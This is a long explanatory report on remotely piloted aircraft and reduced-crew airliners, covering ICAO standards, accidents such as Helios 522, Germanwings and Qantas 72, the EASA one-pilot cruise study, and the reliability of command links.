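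Smoke, lost pressure and intruders rarely overcome an airline crew, so the case for moving airline pilots to the ground depends mostly on the rest, relief and help from colleagues they would get there. Nobody has accident figures that show how much these would improve safety. The case is stronger for small cargo aircraft, which often fly with a single, sometimes tired, pilot and no one to take over.

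### Three ways to control an aircraft from the ground

"Remotely piloted" can describe three designs that make very different demands on the command link: direct control, autopilot commands and supervision.

In direct control, a pilot on the ground moves a stick and throttle, and the aircraft's control surfaces and engine respond. US Air Force crews have flown Predator and Reaper drones this way, particularly during take-off and landing. Delay makes direct control difficult over a satellite link. A radio signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 35,800 km above the equator, and back down. The pilot therefore sees the aircraft move at least 0.24 seconds late, and a correction takes at least another 0.24 seconds to arrive. In those 0.48 seconds, an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers more than 30 metres. Pilots tend to overcorrect when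 what they see is out of date, so the Air Force traditionally had a separate crew near the runway land the aircraft over a direct radio link. If the link drops, an autopilot has to take over at once.

With autopilot commands, the pilot sends a heading, an altitude, a speed or a list of points to fly over, and onboard computers steer the aircraft. A half-second delay hardly matters to a climb that takes several minutes. The pilot of a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, works this way, using a keyboard and mouse.

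Under supervision, the aircraft flies the whole route by itself, including take-off and landing. The remote pilot talks to controllers, approves changes of plan and intervenes if something looks wrong, for example by ordering a diversion or telling the aircraft to abandon a landing.

In most modern civil projects, a remote pilot supervises the aircraft and intervenes by sending commands to the autopilot. Reliable Robotics and Joby operate their converted Caravans this way, and Wisk plans to do the same with its air taxi. Another American company, Elroy Air, makes the Chaparral, which takes off vertically and carries more than 500 pounds (227 kg) of cargo. For a week in late August 2026, it flew from Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana with nobody aboard. Controllers handled it alongside the airport's other traffic, according to *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* (Popa, 2026).

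This design narrows the gap between remote piloting and automating one function at a time, because both need the same automation aboard the aircraft. The remaining dispute is largely about whether the pilot may leave the cockpit before the automation has a long service record with a pilot aboard.

### The system, and one flight with it

Regulators treat the aircraft as one part of a larger system, which also includes the command link and one or more ground stations.

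The ground station, officially the remote pilot station, serves as the cockpit. The rules provide for recorders in both the station and the aircraft, so accident investigators can examine them. A station may be able to control several types of aircraft, and it may be in a different country from the aircraft it controls.

The command link can run through ground antennas or satellites. A paper for a 2023 conference of the ITU, the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, summarises ICAO's security requirements for the link. They include authentication, which proves that a command comes from the right station, and protection against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and resends it later. An operator that rents any part of the link from a communications company needs a written agreement covering performance, security and outages, and the operator's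 national regulator must approve the agreement.

Detect-and-avoid equipment replaces the view from the cockpit window. It finds other aircraft, typically with radar, cameras or receivers that pick up their position broadcasts, and works out how to keep clear of them.

Suppose an operator uses such a system to fly parcels across a border. Under Fiji's rules and normal practice, the flight would go roughly as follows.

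1. Before departure, the operator loads the route that the aircraft will follow if the link fails. The pilot picks emergency landing sites, putting the safety of people on the ground ahead of saving the aircraft.
2. The pilot checks the quality of the link. If it is too poor for safe control, the aircraft may not taxi.
3. The tower clears the aircraft for take-off. The pilot usually hears the controller through the aircraft's own radio, which passes the voice down the command link, and replies the same way.
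4. On the pilot's command, the aircraft accelerates along the runway and takes off. If the link deteriorates during the run, the pilot must abandon the take-off, provided that it is safe to do so.
5. In the climb, a controller assigns a new altitude. The pilot enters it at the station and watches the aircraft level off. If the detect-and-avoid equipment warns of converging traffic, the pilot agrees a turn with the controller.
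6. Beyond the range of the ground antennas, the link switches to a satellite. The pilot first confirms that the new connection is good enough.
7. A second station, nearer the destination, takes over. Only one station may control the aircraft at a time. The first pilot stays responsible until the second confirms having control, and the first station must be able to take the aircraft back if the handover fails. The second station's settings must match the aircraft's, a precaution against the kind of mistake made at Nogales.
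8. The pilot may not let the approach continue below 1,000 feet above the airport without being satisfied, from the reported state of the runway, that the aircraft can land safely.
9. The aircraft lands itself. The pilot remains responsible for it until it has stopped and its engine is off.

The pilot makes most of the decisions on this flight but does almost none of the steering. Much of the work is checking the link and handing over control, jobs that do not exist in a cockpit.

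### Taking an airliner over from its crew

A separate proposal would leave the crew in the cockpit but let someone on the ground take control in an emergency. It became prominent after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Sixteen days later President George W. Bush said the government would look at technology allowing controllers "to take over distressed aircraft and land it by remote control".

Two later accidents revived the idea. On 14 August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, for Athens with 121 people aboard. Engineers had left the cabin pressure control in its manual setting after a test, and the crew missed it in their checks, so the cabin did not pressurise properly as the aircraft climbed. A warning horn sounded, but the same horn is used on the ground to warn that an aircraft is not correctly set for take-off, and the crew apparently mistook it for that warning.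 They were still discussing the problem with their company by radio when lack of oxygen overcame them.

The autopilot levelled off at 34,000 feet, followed the programmed route and circled near Athens. Greek fighter pilots flew alongside and saw the first officer slumped in his seat and the captain's seat empty. Near the end, a flight attendant with a pilot's licence reached the controls, but the engines were running out of fuel. The aircraft crashed almost three hours after take-off, and everyone aboard died.

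A ground takeover could plausibly have saved this flight. The aircraft was working and had plenty of fuel, and nobody aboard would have resisted. If someone on the ground had ordered a descent soon after the crew stopped answering, the aircraft would have reached breathable air within minutes, and the pilots might have recovered. After an hour or more, most of the people aboard were probably beyond help. Landing the aircraft would also have required remote control of the flaps, landing gear and brakes, which an ordinary autopilot does not operate.

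But onboard automation could have started Helios 522's descent without a link to the ground, as Garmin's emergency descent mode does in small aircraft and a similar function does in the Airbus A350. The accident is therefore at least as good an argument for automating emergency descent as for remote piloting.

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320, was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people aboard. When the captain left the cockpit, the first officer locked him out and changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He ignored calls from controllers while the captain tried to break down the door, a reinforced type that airlines had installed after 2001 to keep hijackers out. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing everyone aboard. French investigators concluded that the first officer, who had hidden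 a mental illness from the airline, crashed it deliberately.

To prevent this, someone on the ground would have had to recognise within those ten minutes that the descent was not an ordinary emergency. Controllers noticed it and called repeatedly, but the silence could equally have meant a radio failure or an unconscious crew. The ground would then have needed a link that the first officer could not disconnect and the authority to override his controls. An onboard system that prevents flight into terrain might have been quicker, but it would also have had to overrule him, so stopping a determined pilot by either route requires a system that can lock a pilot out.

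Boeing had already designed such a lockout, applying for a patent in 2003 and receiving it in November 2006. The patent describes an automatic flight system that the pilots could switch on, that sensors could trigger if someone tried to force the cockpit door, or that an airline or government agency could activate by radio. Once on, the system would fly the aircraft to a landing, using a route stored aboard or sent from the ground. It would draw power from a source that people in the cabin and cockpit could not reach, and nobody aboard could turn the system off. Starting in 2004, an EU research project called SAFEE studied ways to steer a hijacked aircraft clear of buildings and land it safely.

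After the Germanwings crash, Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, then head of the German air traffic control company DFS, suggested that engineers reconsider remote takeover. The German pilots' union, Vereinigung Cockpit, was sceptical. No airline has adopted such a system.

A large part of the reason is probably that a takeover is so rarely needed. If the world loses one airliner every five years to an unconscious or murderous crew, then at 38 million scheduled flights a year about one flight in 190 million needs a takeover. A system that wrongly locked out its crew on one flight in 10 million would do so 19 times for every time it was needed. Some of those crews would be dealing with a fault that the system could not handle.

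A takeover system would also have to work on aircraft of many types and ages, in many countries, with agreement on who could use it. Reinforced doors dealt with much of the hijacking threat at far lower cost. A radio channel built to overrule the crew would also be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to seize an aircraft without boarding it.

The proposal combines the weaknesses of both routes, because it depends on the link when losing it would be most dangerous and removes the people aboard who could correct a mistake. A remotely piloted cargo aircraft depends just as much on its link, but its designers can plan every flight around that dependence, and it has no crew to contest control.

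### What the international rules now allow

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention bars aircraft from flying without a pilot over another country's territory unless that country gives special permission. The rule still applies, but ICAO now has common standards for operators who request that permission.

A remotely piloted aircraft on an international flight needs a licence for the remote pilot, a certificate of airworthiness for the aircraft and a certificate for the operator. In April 2024 ICAO announced that the basic rules for all three were in place. The licensing rules came first and have applied since November 2022. The airworthiness rules are in Amendment 108 to Annex 8 of the Chicago Convention, and the operator rules are in the new Part IV of Annex 6.

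An ICAO standard becomes effective on one date, unless a majority of member states have objected, and applicable on a later date, from which states are expected to follow it. Amendment 108 became effective on 12 July 2021 and Part IV on 22 July 2024, and both became applicable on 26 November 2026. ICAO adopted the airworthiness rules early because manufacturers need a longer lead time, according to Uniting Aviation's *ICAO Council makes progress on new remotely piloted aircraft system standards*.

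According to ICAO's summary, Amendment 108 sets requirements for remotely piloted aeroplanes and helicopters, their ground stations and the command link, and includes a template for the aircraft's certificate. When the ICAO Council adopted it, the Council's president, Salvatore Sciacchitano, said that countries could use it in the near term to certify aircraft for cargo and for aerial work, which includes surveying and crop spraying. Passenger flights were to come later.

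Part IV covers how operators run their flights, including handovers, crew duty and contracts for the link. It deals mainly with fully certified aircraft flying under instrument rules in controlled airspace. It does not cover small drones that fly under lighter national rules. The first edition does not support flights with people aboard, so operators could not yet use it to carry passengers between countries in an air taxi without a pilot.

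In March 2026 ICAO was still finalising other parts of the framework, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO "agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration"*. These provisions deal with detect and avoid, link procedures, airport operations and integration with air traffic control, including what happens when a fighter intercepts a remotely piloted aircraft. Until they are ready, the common rules cover who may operate the aircraft more fully than how it should avoid other traffic.

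Even an applicable standard does not bind an operator directly. Each state has to write it into national law, and Article 38 of the convention requires any state that departs from a standard to notify ICAO of the difference. States publish their differences separately, and the published record is incomplete.

- The United States has declared a gap. The FAA's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* lists "remote pilot", "remote pilot station" and two related terms under the licensing annex, because US regulations do not yet contain operating rules for international remotely piloted flights.
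- Australia includes Part IV in its index of differences, effective 14 May 2026, though Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026) does not show in the index itself whether Australia departs from any of it. Under Annex 7, on registration, Airservices Australia (2026) does record a departure: Australia requires registration only for remotely piloted aircraft heavier than 150 kg.
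- Britain intends to implement Amendment 108, as the Law Commission understands it. The commissioners expect that manufacturers will then be able to certify a new aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot aboard under a single type certificate.
- The European Union has been preparing its own airworthiness rules for uncrewed aircraft that need certification, which EASA's *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2024) put forward for comment.
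- Fiji took over ICAO's operating rules almost word for word in February 2025. It will also consider other methods if an operator can show that they are at least as safe.

The American gap matters most in practice because several of the companies closest to certifying large remotely piloted aircraft are American. They can still seek approval to fly within the United States, where most of them plan to start.

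Part IV also assumes that every flight has a remote pilot. An aircraft whose flight nobody can intervene in still needs special permission under Article 8, but it has no equivalent operating standards. In October 2026 ICAO's Legal Committee confirmed that the organisation should continue working out how the convention applies to aircraft with no pilot aboard (Thome, 2026, *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*). The committee wants to keep countries from writing conflicting rules.

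## The case for keeping two pilots in the cockpit

ICAO's first operating rules for remotely piloted aircraft exclude flights with people aboard, and every large airliner still carries at least two pilots. Manufacturers have asked European regulators to let one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps. Pilots' unions object on principle and want both pilots in the cockpit at every stage of every flight. The regulators have so far refused the request because nobody has yet shown the change to be safe enough.

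### What a second pilot adds

Airlines have about one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, on IATA's five-year average, so changing the number of pilots could worsen safety much more than it could improve it. "Two pilots check each other's work, share the load when things go wrong," said Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The ITF, a global federation of transport unions, joined ALPA's campaign in December 2026.

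The low accident rate also makes a smaller crew hard to test. Airlines would have to complete about 17 million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no less safe. At 1,000 such flights a day, that would take 46 years. In the meantime, a moderate loss of safety could go unnoticed.

However, the accident rate does not show how much of the safety comes from the second pilot. Airliners once also carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Manufacturers replaced them one after another, and accidents kept falling. ALPA wanted to keep a third crew member until a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the new jets. Manufacturers can fairly cite this precedent, but removing the engineer left two people who could each fly the aircraft and watch the other, and removing one of them would end that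 check.

Accident statistics also miss problems that a colleague caught in time. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), part of a European study of reduced crews and single-pilot operations (SiPOs), includes a survey of pilots. The 4,161 who answered the relevant questions reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define "subtle", the answers probably include ordinary tiredness, and pilots who had noticed a case may have been more likely to reply. Even a tenth of that rate would mean thousands of cases a year.

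Rutten and colleagues cite FAA guidance covering 1980 to 1989, when US scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the data come from accident records, which would probably omit a lone pilot who felt faint, recovered and landed. But 51 safe landings out of 51 is strong evidence that the second pilot works as a backup.

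The second pilot can fail as a backup when one cause disables both pilots, as lack of oxygen did on the Helios flight. There is also no backup when one pilot leaves the cockpit. The Germanwings first officer deliberately crashed the aircraft when he was alone for a few minutes, and a one-pilot cruise would leave someone alone for hours on every flight.

### The Hudson ditching

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after taking off from New York's LaGuardia airport. Both engines lost almost all thrust. First officer Jeffrey Skiles had been flying, but Captain Chesley Sullenberger took over, started the auxiliary power unit (a small generator engine in the tail) and talked to the controller, who offered runways at LaGuardia and at Teterboro in New Jersey. Meanwhile, Skiles got through about a third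 of the checklist for restarting the engines, which the manufacturer had written for a failure at high altitude. Sullenberger judged that they could not reach either airport and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and everyone survived.

The flight shows that a crew can solve a problem for which the designers had supplied no complete procedure. One pilot flew and chose where to land while the other tried to restart the engines and called out speeds and heights. A lone pilot would have had to drop one of those jobs, most likely the engine restart. The engines could not be restarted, so the outcome might have been the same.

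Automation helped too. The NTSB found that starting the auxiliary power unit early kept the flight computers fully powered, so they could keep protecting the aircraft against a stall as it slowed towards the water. The investigators also tested in a simulator whether pilots could have reached a runway. Pilots who turned back at once succeeded in eight of 15 attempts, but the one attempt that allowed 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do failed. A computer that recognised the failure instantly might therefore have landed on a runway, or it might have crashed into the city on the way, and one ditching is too little evidence to tell which would happen more often.

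### Qantas Flight 72

Three months earlier the automation itself had caused an emergency. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard. One of the three units that feed flight data to the computers began sending spikes of false readings, including some for the angle at which the wing meets the air (the angle of attack), which is used to detect a stall. The flight control computers reacted to a stall that wasn't happening and pushed the nose down. The aircraft dropped 690 feet, throwing people who were not strapped in against the ceiling. A smaller dive followed within three minutes. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The crew flew the rest of the way by hand and landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia.

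The A330's software was designed to ignore a spike in the data by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but it could not handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Australian investigators found no other case of this failure in about 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. That rate is within the limit for a hazardous failure (one in 10 million hours), so equipment can meet its target and still injure a hundred people. Airbus later changed the software.

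The accident is good evidence that certified software can still contain a dangerous fault, and that someone should be able to distrust it. After the second dive the crew no longer knew which systems to trust, and they treated the aircraft as unreliable until it was on the ground. But they did not prevent either dive, and no number of pilots could have acted quickly enough to do so. When the captain pulled back on the stick, the aircraft did not respond until the computers dropped the false command, less than two seconds later.

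The flight had three pilots. When the trouble began, the first officer had just left for a break and a second officer was in the right-hand seat. With only one pilot in the cockpit during cruise, the captain would have had to handle two dives, a stream of false warnings and many injured people in the cabin alone while a colleague woke up.

### The European study of one-pilot cruise

Airbus and the French business-jet maker Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations", according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing but would take turns resting during cruise. EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The rules already allow toilet breaks and a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes for one pilot, followed by 20 minutes to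 wake up. The proposal would extend the time one pilot spends alone to about two and a half hours.

EASA commissioned NLR and its partners to find out whether flying with one pilot asleep could be as safe as flying with both awake. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents their conclusions. The team listed the situations a crew may have to handle, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked how each would go with only one pilot awake. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

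In an A320 simulator experiment, pilots flying alone found the workload comfortable or lighter, but they were bored throughout. Eighty percent of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had nodded off for moments. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. This is only partly reassuring, because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes. Crews also struggled to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, but the researchers had not given them a briefing procedure for it.

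The other experiment used an A350 simulator and put lone pilots through system failures and medical emergencies in the cabin. In one run, a pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew caught the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Almost all the participants worried about the lack of cross-checking. Workload during complicated failures varied widely between crews, and pilots who called their colleague back early had an easier time than those who waited.

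The diversion error is only one case, and it supports both sides. The pilot flying alone made a mistake that a second pilot would probably have caught, but the proposed safeguard worked, since the sleeping pilot came back in time to correct it. That safeguard would be much weaker in an emergency that left only a few minutes to respond.

### Waking up, passing out and checking

People think badly for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Rutten and colleagues cite research in which it lasted up to 35 minutes. The experiments barred the woken pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants in the A350 simulator had difficulty following this procedure. Some called a fixed wait unrealistic, particularly if the woken pilot was the captain. The researchers expect pilots to ignore such a rule in a real emergency, and people who have just woken tend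 to overrate how well they are thinking.

The worst case is a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, which leaves a person only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. The researchers could not say whether this is possible.

With only one pilot in the cockpit, there must be another way to detect that the pilot is incapacitated. The benchmark is a 1971 simulation in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds, and between 30 seconds and four minutes, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. On a normal approach an airliner descends about 1,000 feet in 90 seconds, so even two pilots may discover the problem late. In cruise, with the autopilot on, 90 seconds is usually soon enough. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could match this benchmark for the full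 range of problems, from drowsiness to confusion to collapse. Cameras and eye trackers can miss signs that a colleague would notice, such as sweating or a strange answer, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. A button that the pilot must press at intervals, as on some trains, could detect a collapse but would not reliably detect muddled thinking. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but many cargo flights have no flight attendant.

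The study puts the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation for airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, almost certainly per flight hour, though it does not state the unit. Aviation doctors have traditionally accepted a yearly risk of up to 1%, which is about one in 900,000 per hour when spread over the 8,760 hours in a year. The companion report on single-pilot flight gives a much lower figure for airline pilots in general, 0.45 per 10 million flight hours. This looks like a decimal error, because the FAA study the report cites implies about 0.45 per million.

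If the risk of sudden collapse is one in a million per hour, two rest periods of two and a half hours would bring a collapse of the lone pilot on about one flight in 200,000. If a regulator treated an undetected collapse as a catastrophic failure, with the usual limit of one in a billion hours, the equipment that detects the collapse and keeps the aircraft safe could fail in no more than one case in 1,000. Much aircraft equipment has to meet a stricter requirement, and engineers could plausibly meet this one for a pilot who has slumped unconscious. The subtle cases in the survey are harder, because they were 2,000 times more frequent and no sensor yet detects them reliably.

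Pilots also need the toilet about every two hours on average, and a lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer than that. If that pilot urgently had to go, the only alert pilot could be away from the controls while the other was still groggy from sleep.

### What the study could and could not settle

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for one-pilot cruise. This is weaker than finding that one-pilot cruise is more dangerous. The people proposing the change had the burden of proof and had not met it.

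The final report does not give the number of pilots in either experiment, though it describes the number in the A320 simulator as low. "80%" might mean four out of five or eight out of ten, and an experiment that small would detect only the largest effects on performance. The finding of "no difference" in handling the engine fire is therefore weak evidence that sleep inertia does no harm, and one wrong diversion is weak evidence of how often lone pilots choose badly.

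More seriously, the manufacturers told the researchers that the aircraft would monitor the pilot and support the handover briefings but gave no details of the planned equipment, so the team could not judge how well it would work. The study therefore assessed roughly today's cockpits with one fewer pilot. According to Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, Airbus, Dassault and Embraer were all members of the project's consultation group, alongside pilots' associations and airlines. Companies understandably keep products secret during development, but they can't expect credit for safeguards that no outsider has examined.

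The project also received unusually little publicity. In September 2023, EASA asked the team to stop updating the project website, and it decided against presentations at public events. The project set no target for scientific articles because the subject was so sensitive. The reports are public, but fewer outside researchers will have tested the methods than such an important question deserves.

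The unions call the proposal cost-cutting. Rutten and colleagues found, awkwardly for the manufacturers, that airlines would pay for new equipment, procedures and training, and would save little unless regulators also let crews work longer. On the longest flights, airlines would save by carrying fewer relief pilots, which requires longer duty limits. The researchers found no sign that regulators planned to change those limits. Pilots would have more chances to sleep on board, but the researchers could not say whether they would be better rested.

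### One pilot for the whole flight

The companion report considered the more radical step of flying with a single pilot from take-off to landing. Many small business jets already fly this way. Rutten and colleagues do not think the practice can simply carry over to airliners, because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly on the ground that fewer people would die in a crash.

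In September 2026 the FAA also became stricter about small jets, ending exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citations. Aviation Week's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citations* reports that the agency cited safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemptions' training and operating conditions. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two groups representing operators and owners asked the agency to release its data. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was flying alone or flying alone without the required training.

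For airliners, the companion report looked at several substitutes for the second pilot:

- Another member of staff on board, such as a flight attendant or an off-duty pilot, could be trained to land the aircraft. Airlines would need one on every flight and would have to keep their skills up, which would eat into the savings.
- Automation could take over the second pilot's work, leaving the remaining pilot as manager and decision-maker.
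- A ground operator could watch several flights and give one of them full attention when its pilot needed help.
- A ground operator could act as co-pilot for one flight from start to finish. The researchers dismissed this idea because it saves no labour and makes communication harder.

Under the third arrangement, the ground operator would cross-check the pilot's decisions and take over if the pilot became incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues identify two weaknesses: the arrangement depends on a secure, reliable command link, and the operator may be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded. An operator watching several flights also cannot continuously cross-check each one, so even with a perfect link, much of a second pilot's work would go undone.

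Near the ground, a lone pilot has no time to call for help. The researchers concluded that an airliner with one pilot must be able to fly itself, including abandoning or completing a take-off, choosing an airport and landing. The pilot would contribute mainly by making decisions in situations nobody foresaw. A single-pilot airliner therefore needs nearly all the automation of an airliner without pilots, so it is not a cheap intermediate step.

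### The manufacturers' reply and the rules in late 2026

Airbus has argued that new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase", as quoted by Travel Tomorrow. In a 2022 presentation, summarised in the companion report, the company said its design would manage drowsiness and incapacitation, reduce workload, help with failures, make errors less likely and allow a safe toilet break. Most of the problems in the NLR study are on that list, so Airbus evidently anticipated them. Its best reply to the study is that the researchers tested one-pilot cruise without the equipment meant to make it safe. That is true, and Airbus should disclose the equipment and let others test it.

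In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on the rules from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the study appeared that June, the agency deleted the section on one-pilot cruise from its strategic priorities, citing the study's conclusion, in the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025), published in November. The rulemaking task, originally called *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, now has a title about "smart cockpits" that doesn't mention crew size, and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists it as on hold. The agency expected to finish a fully revised plan towards the end of 2026, to apply from 2027, so the task could return in some form.

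EASA still wants manufacturers to develop monitors of pilots' alertness and tools that reduce workload, and to use them first in cockpits with two pilots. Only data from that experience could justify reconsidering crew size. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit. The delay matters commercially, and Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, suggests that projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may stay in the laboratory for years without regulators' support.

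### Does the result count against full automation?

Most of the study's objections to flying with one pilot concern the pilot who remains, so even if regulators cannot accept one pilot, it does not follow that they cannot accept none.

| Problem | One pilot alone in cruise | Remote pilot | Nobody able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot collapses or dozes off | Equipment must notice and keep the aircraft safe until a colleague wakes | Someone in the control room may notice and take over through the link | Does not arise |
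| The relief pilot is groggy | For up to 35 minutes | Does not arise if the relief is awake and on shift | Does not arise |
| Nobody checks a decision | The pilot must check alone | A colleague can check, if one is free | Onboard systems must catch their own errors |
| Something happens that no designer foresaw | One pilot copes until help is ready | The pilot copes with what the sensors and link deliver | Onboard systems must cope |

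The top two rows count particularly against the half-way step of flying with one pilot. It still depends on a human but removes the colleague who made that dependence safe. One pilot could therefore be less safe than two, and also less safe than none if the automation were good enough to fly without a pilot.

The study did not test an aircraft that flies without a pilot, so it does not support one either. Rutten and colleagues judged that automation could not yet match a pilot's judgement in fast-changing emergencies. Full automation would have to meet the same test of equivalent safety, with no pilot to handle what the equipment could not. A manufacturer that could not show outsiders how its aircraft would detect a sleeping pilot is some way from showing that the aircraft needs no pilot.

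The strongest argument for keeping two pilots is that airlines should test automation before it replaces one of them. A system that monitors a pilot's alertness can run for years with both pilots in the cockpit. Airlines could then compare its reports with what the other pilot saw and count the misses and false alarms, without anyone's safety depending on the system. They could test a system that suggests diversion airports in the same way. The unions do not object to using automation like this. The ITF's director of civil aviation, Bilal Malkawi, says that automation "must support a two-pilot crew, not replace them".

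The unions and EASA would disagree with each other if the results were good. EASA has said it might change its mind if data from two-pilot flying prove the equipment's benefit. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight, and it names no evidence that would be enough to change that. Unions have jobs as well as passengers to protect, and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so neither should judge the data.

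## When the radio link fails or is attacked

Unlike a crew on board, a remote pilot can suddenly lose control of the aircraft because the radio link has failed. The aircraft must then fly itself until it regains contact or lands. If that takes most of the equipment a fully autonomous aircraft would need, remote piloting is less of an alternative to onboard automation than it first appears.

### How the link works, and what delay does

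The command link carries the pilot's instructions to the aircraft and returns reports of its position, speed and condition. The UK Civil Aviation Authority notes that it often also relays the pilot's conversations with air traffic control. One failure can therefore cut the pilot off from both the aircraft and the controller.

The simplest link runs straight from a ground antenna to the aircraft. The curve of the Earth limits its range to roughly 225 km for an aircraft at 3,000 metres and about 70 km at 300 metres. The signal covers that distance in less than a thousandth of a second, though the equipment that encodes and routes it adds more delay. To go farther, an operator needs a chain of ground antennas or a satellite. A geostationary satellite adds about 0.24 seconds each way. Satellites in low orbit cut the travel time to around a hundredth of a second, but each one passes overhead in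 minutes, so the link must keep switching between them.

Delay makes pilots who fly by hand overcorrect. Suppose an aircraft rocks from side to side once every two seconds and the pilot takes a quarter of a second to react. That reaction time is an eighth of a cycle, or 45 degrees out of 360. The aircraft adds about 90 degrees more because its bank angle builds up gradually while the pilot holds the stick over. The total of 135 degrees is safely below 180, the point at which each correction arrives half a cycle late and makes the rocking worse. A round trip through a geostationary satellite adds 0.48 seconds, or another 86 degrees, which brings the total to 221. To restore the original margin, the pilot has to correct about three times more slowly, which may be tolerable at altitude but not in gusts just above a runway.

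### What the standards require

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *OSO 6*, guidance for drone operators, lists four main measures of a link's performance. The best-known target values come from DO-377, published by RTCA, the US body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment. Tolpegin, who runs a company that sells such links, quotes some of RTCA's values in *Why RTCA DO-377 Compliance Is Essential to Advanced Air Mobility*.

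| Measure | What it means | Value in DO-377 |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The link works when the pilot needs it | At least a 99.999% chance per flight hour of no interruption longer than 3 seconds (99.9% on the ground and at airports without a control tower) |
| Continuity | A working link keeps working | The same |
| Integrity | Errors do not slip through unnoticed | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance of an undetected error per flight hour |
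| Transaction time | Messages arrive soon enough to be useful | One way, under 0.155 seconds for talking to controllers and under 1 second for everything else |

In most airspace, a link is allowed one interruption of more than three seconds per 100,000 flight hours. Signals sent through geostationary satellites exceed the limit on speech delay, so an operator using one would need another way to talk to controllers, such as a telephone line. The international rules permit this.

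These are targets, and the standards behind them are still incomplete. RTCA (2026) finished its first standards for ground radio links before turning to satellites, and it plans to revise the ground standard based on early experience. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a draft that copies ICAO's text, sets out in detail how to manage a link, but its chapters on particular kinds of satellite and ground link contain only the words "To be developed". EASA's *RPAS Command and Control*, a set of certification conditions, leaves manufacturers to work out how long an interruption their aircraft can safely tolerate.

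### How often links fail

Few large civil aircraft yet fly routinely under remote control, so public data on link reliability are scarce. The clearest civil measurement comes from Skyward (2022), a US company that flew small drones over mobile phone networks. In 274 flights totalling 165 hours, the full command link was available 98.22% of the time, which means it was missing or degraded for about one minute in each hour. Phone networks aim their antennas at people on the ground, so a dedicated aviation link should do much better. Proving that such a link meets the DO-377 target would take about 300,000 flight hours without a long interruption.

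Lost links were a common problem in older incident reports, though the reports don't show how often they happened per flight. *Synthesis of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety Reports* (Joslin, 2015) examined 327 US reports of drone accidents and incidents up to 2014. Equipment failed in 231 events, and about 95 of those (41%) involved a lost command link. Pilots' mistakes in handling the link caused four of the losses. In 14 other cases, the crew lost their voice channel and had to telephone the controllers.

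None of the reports blamed radio interference, but Joslin notes that operators can rarely tell whether it was the cause. Interference can wreck an aircraft. In September 2020 an MQ-9A, a large US Air Force drone, had just landed in Kuwait when a crew from another unit tried to launch a second drone on the same frequency. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021), the first drone lost its uplink, turned left out of control and ran off the runway.

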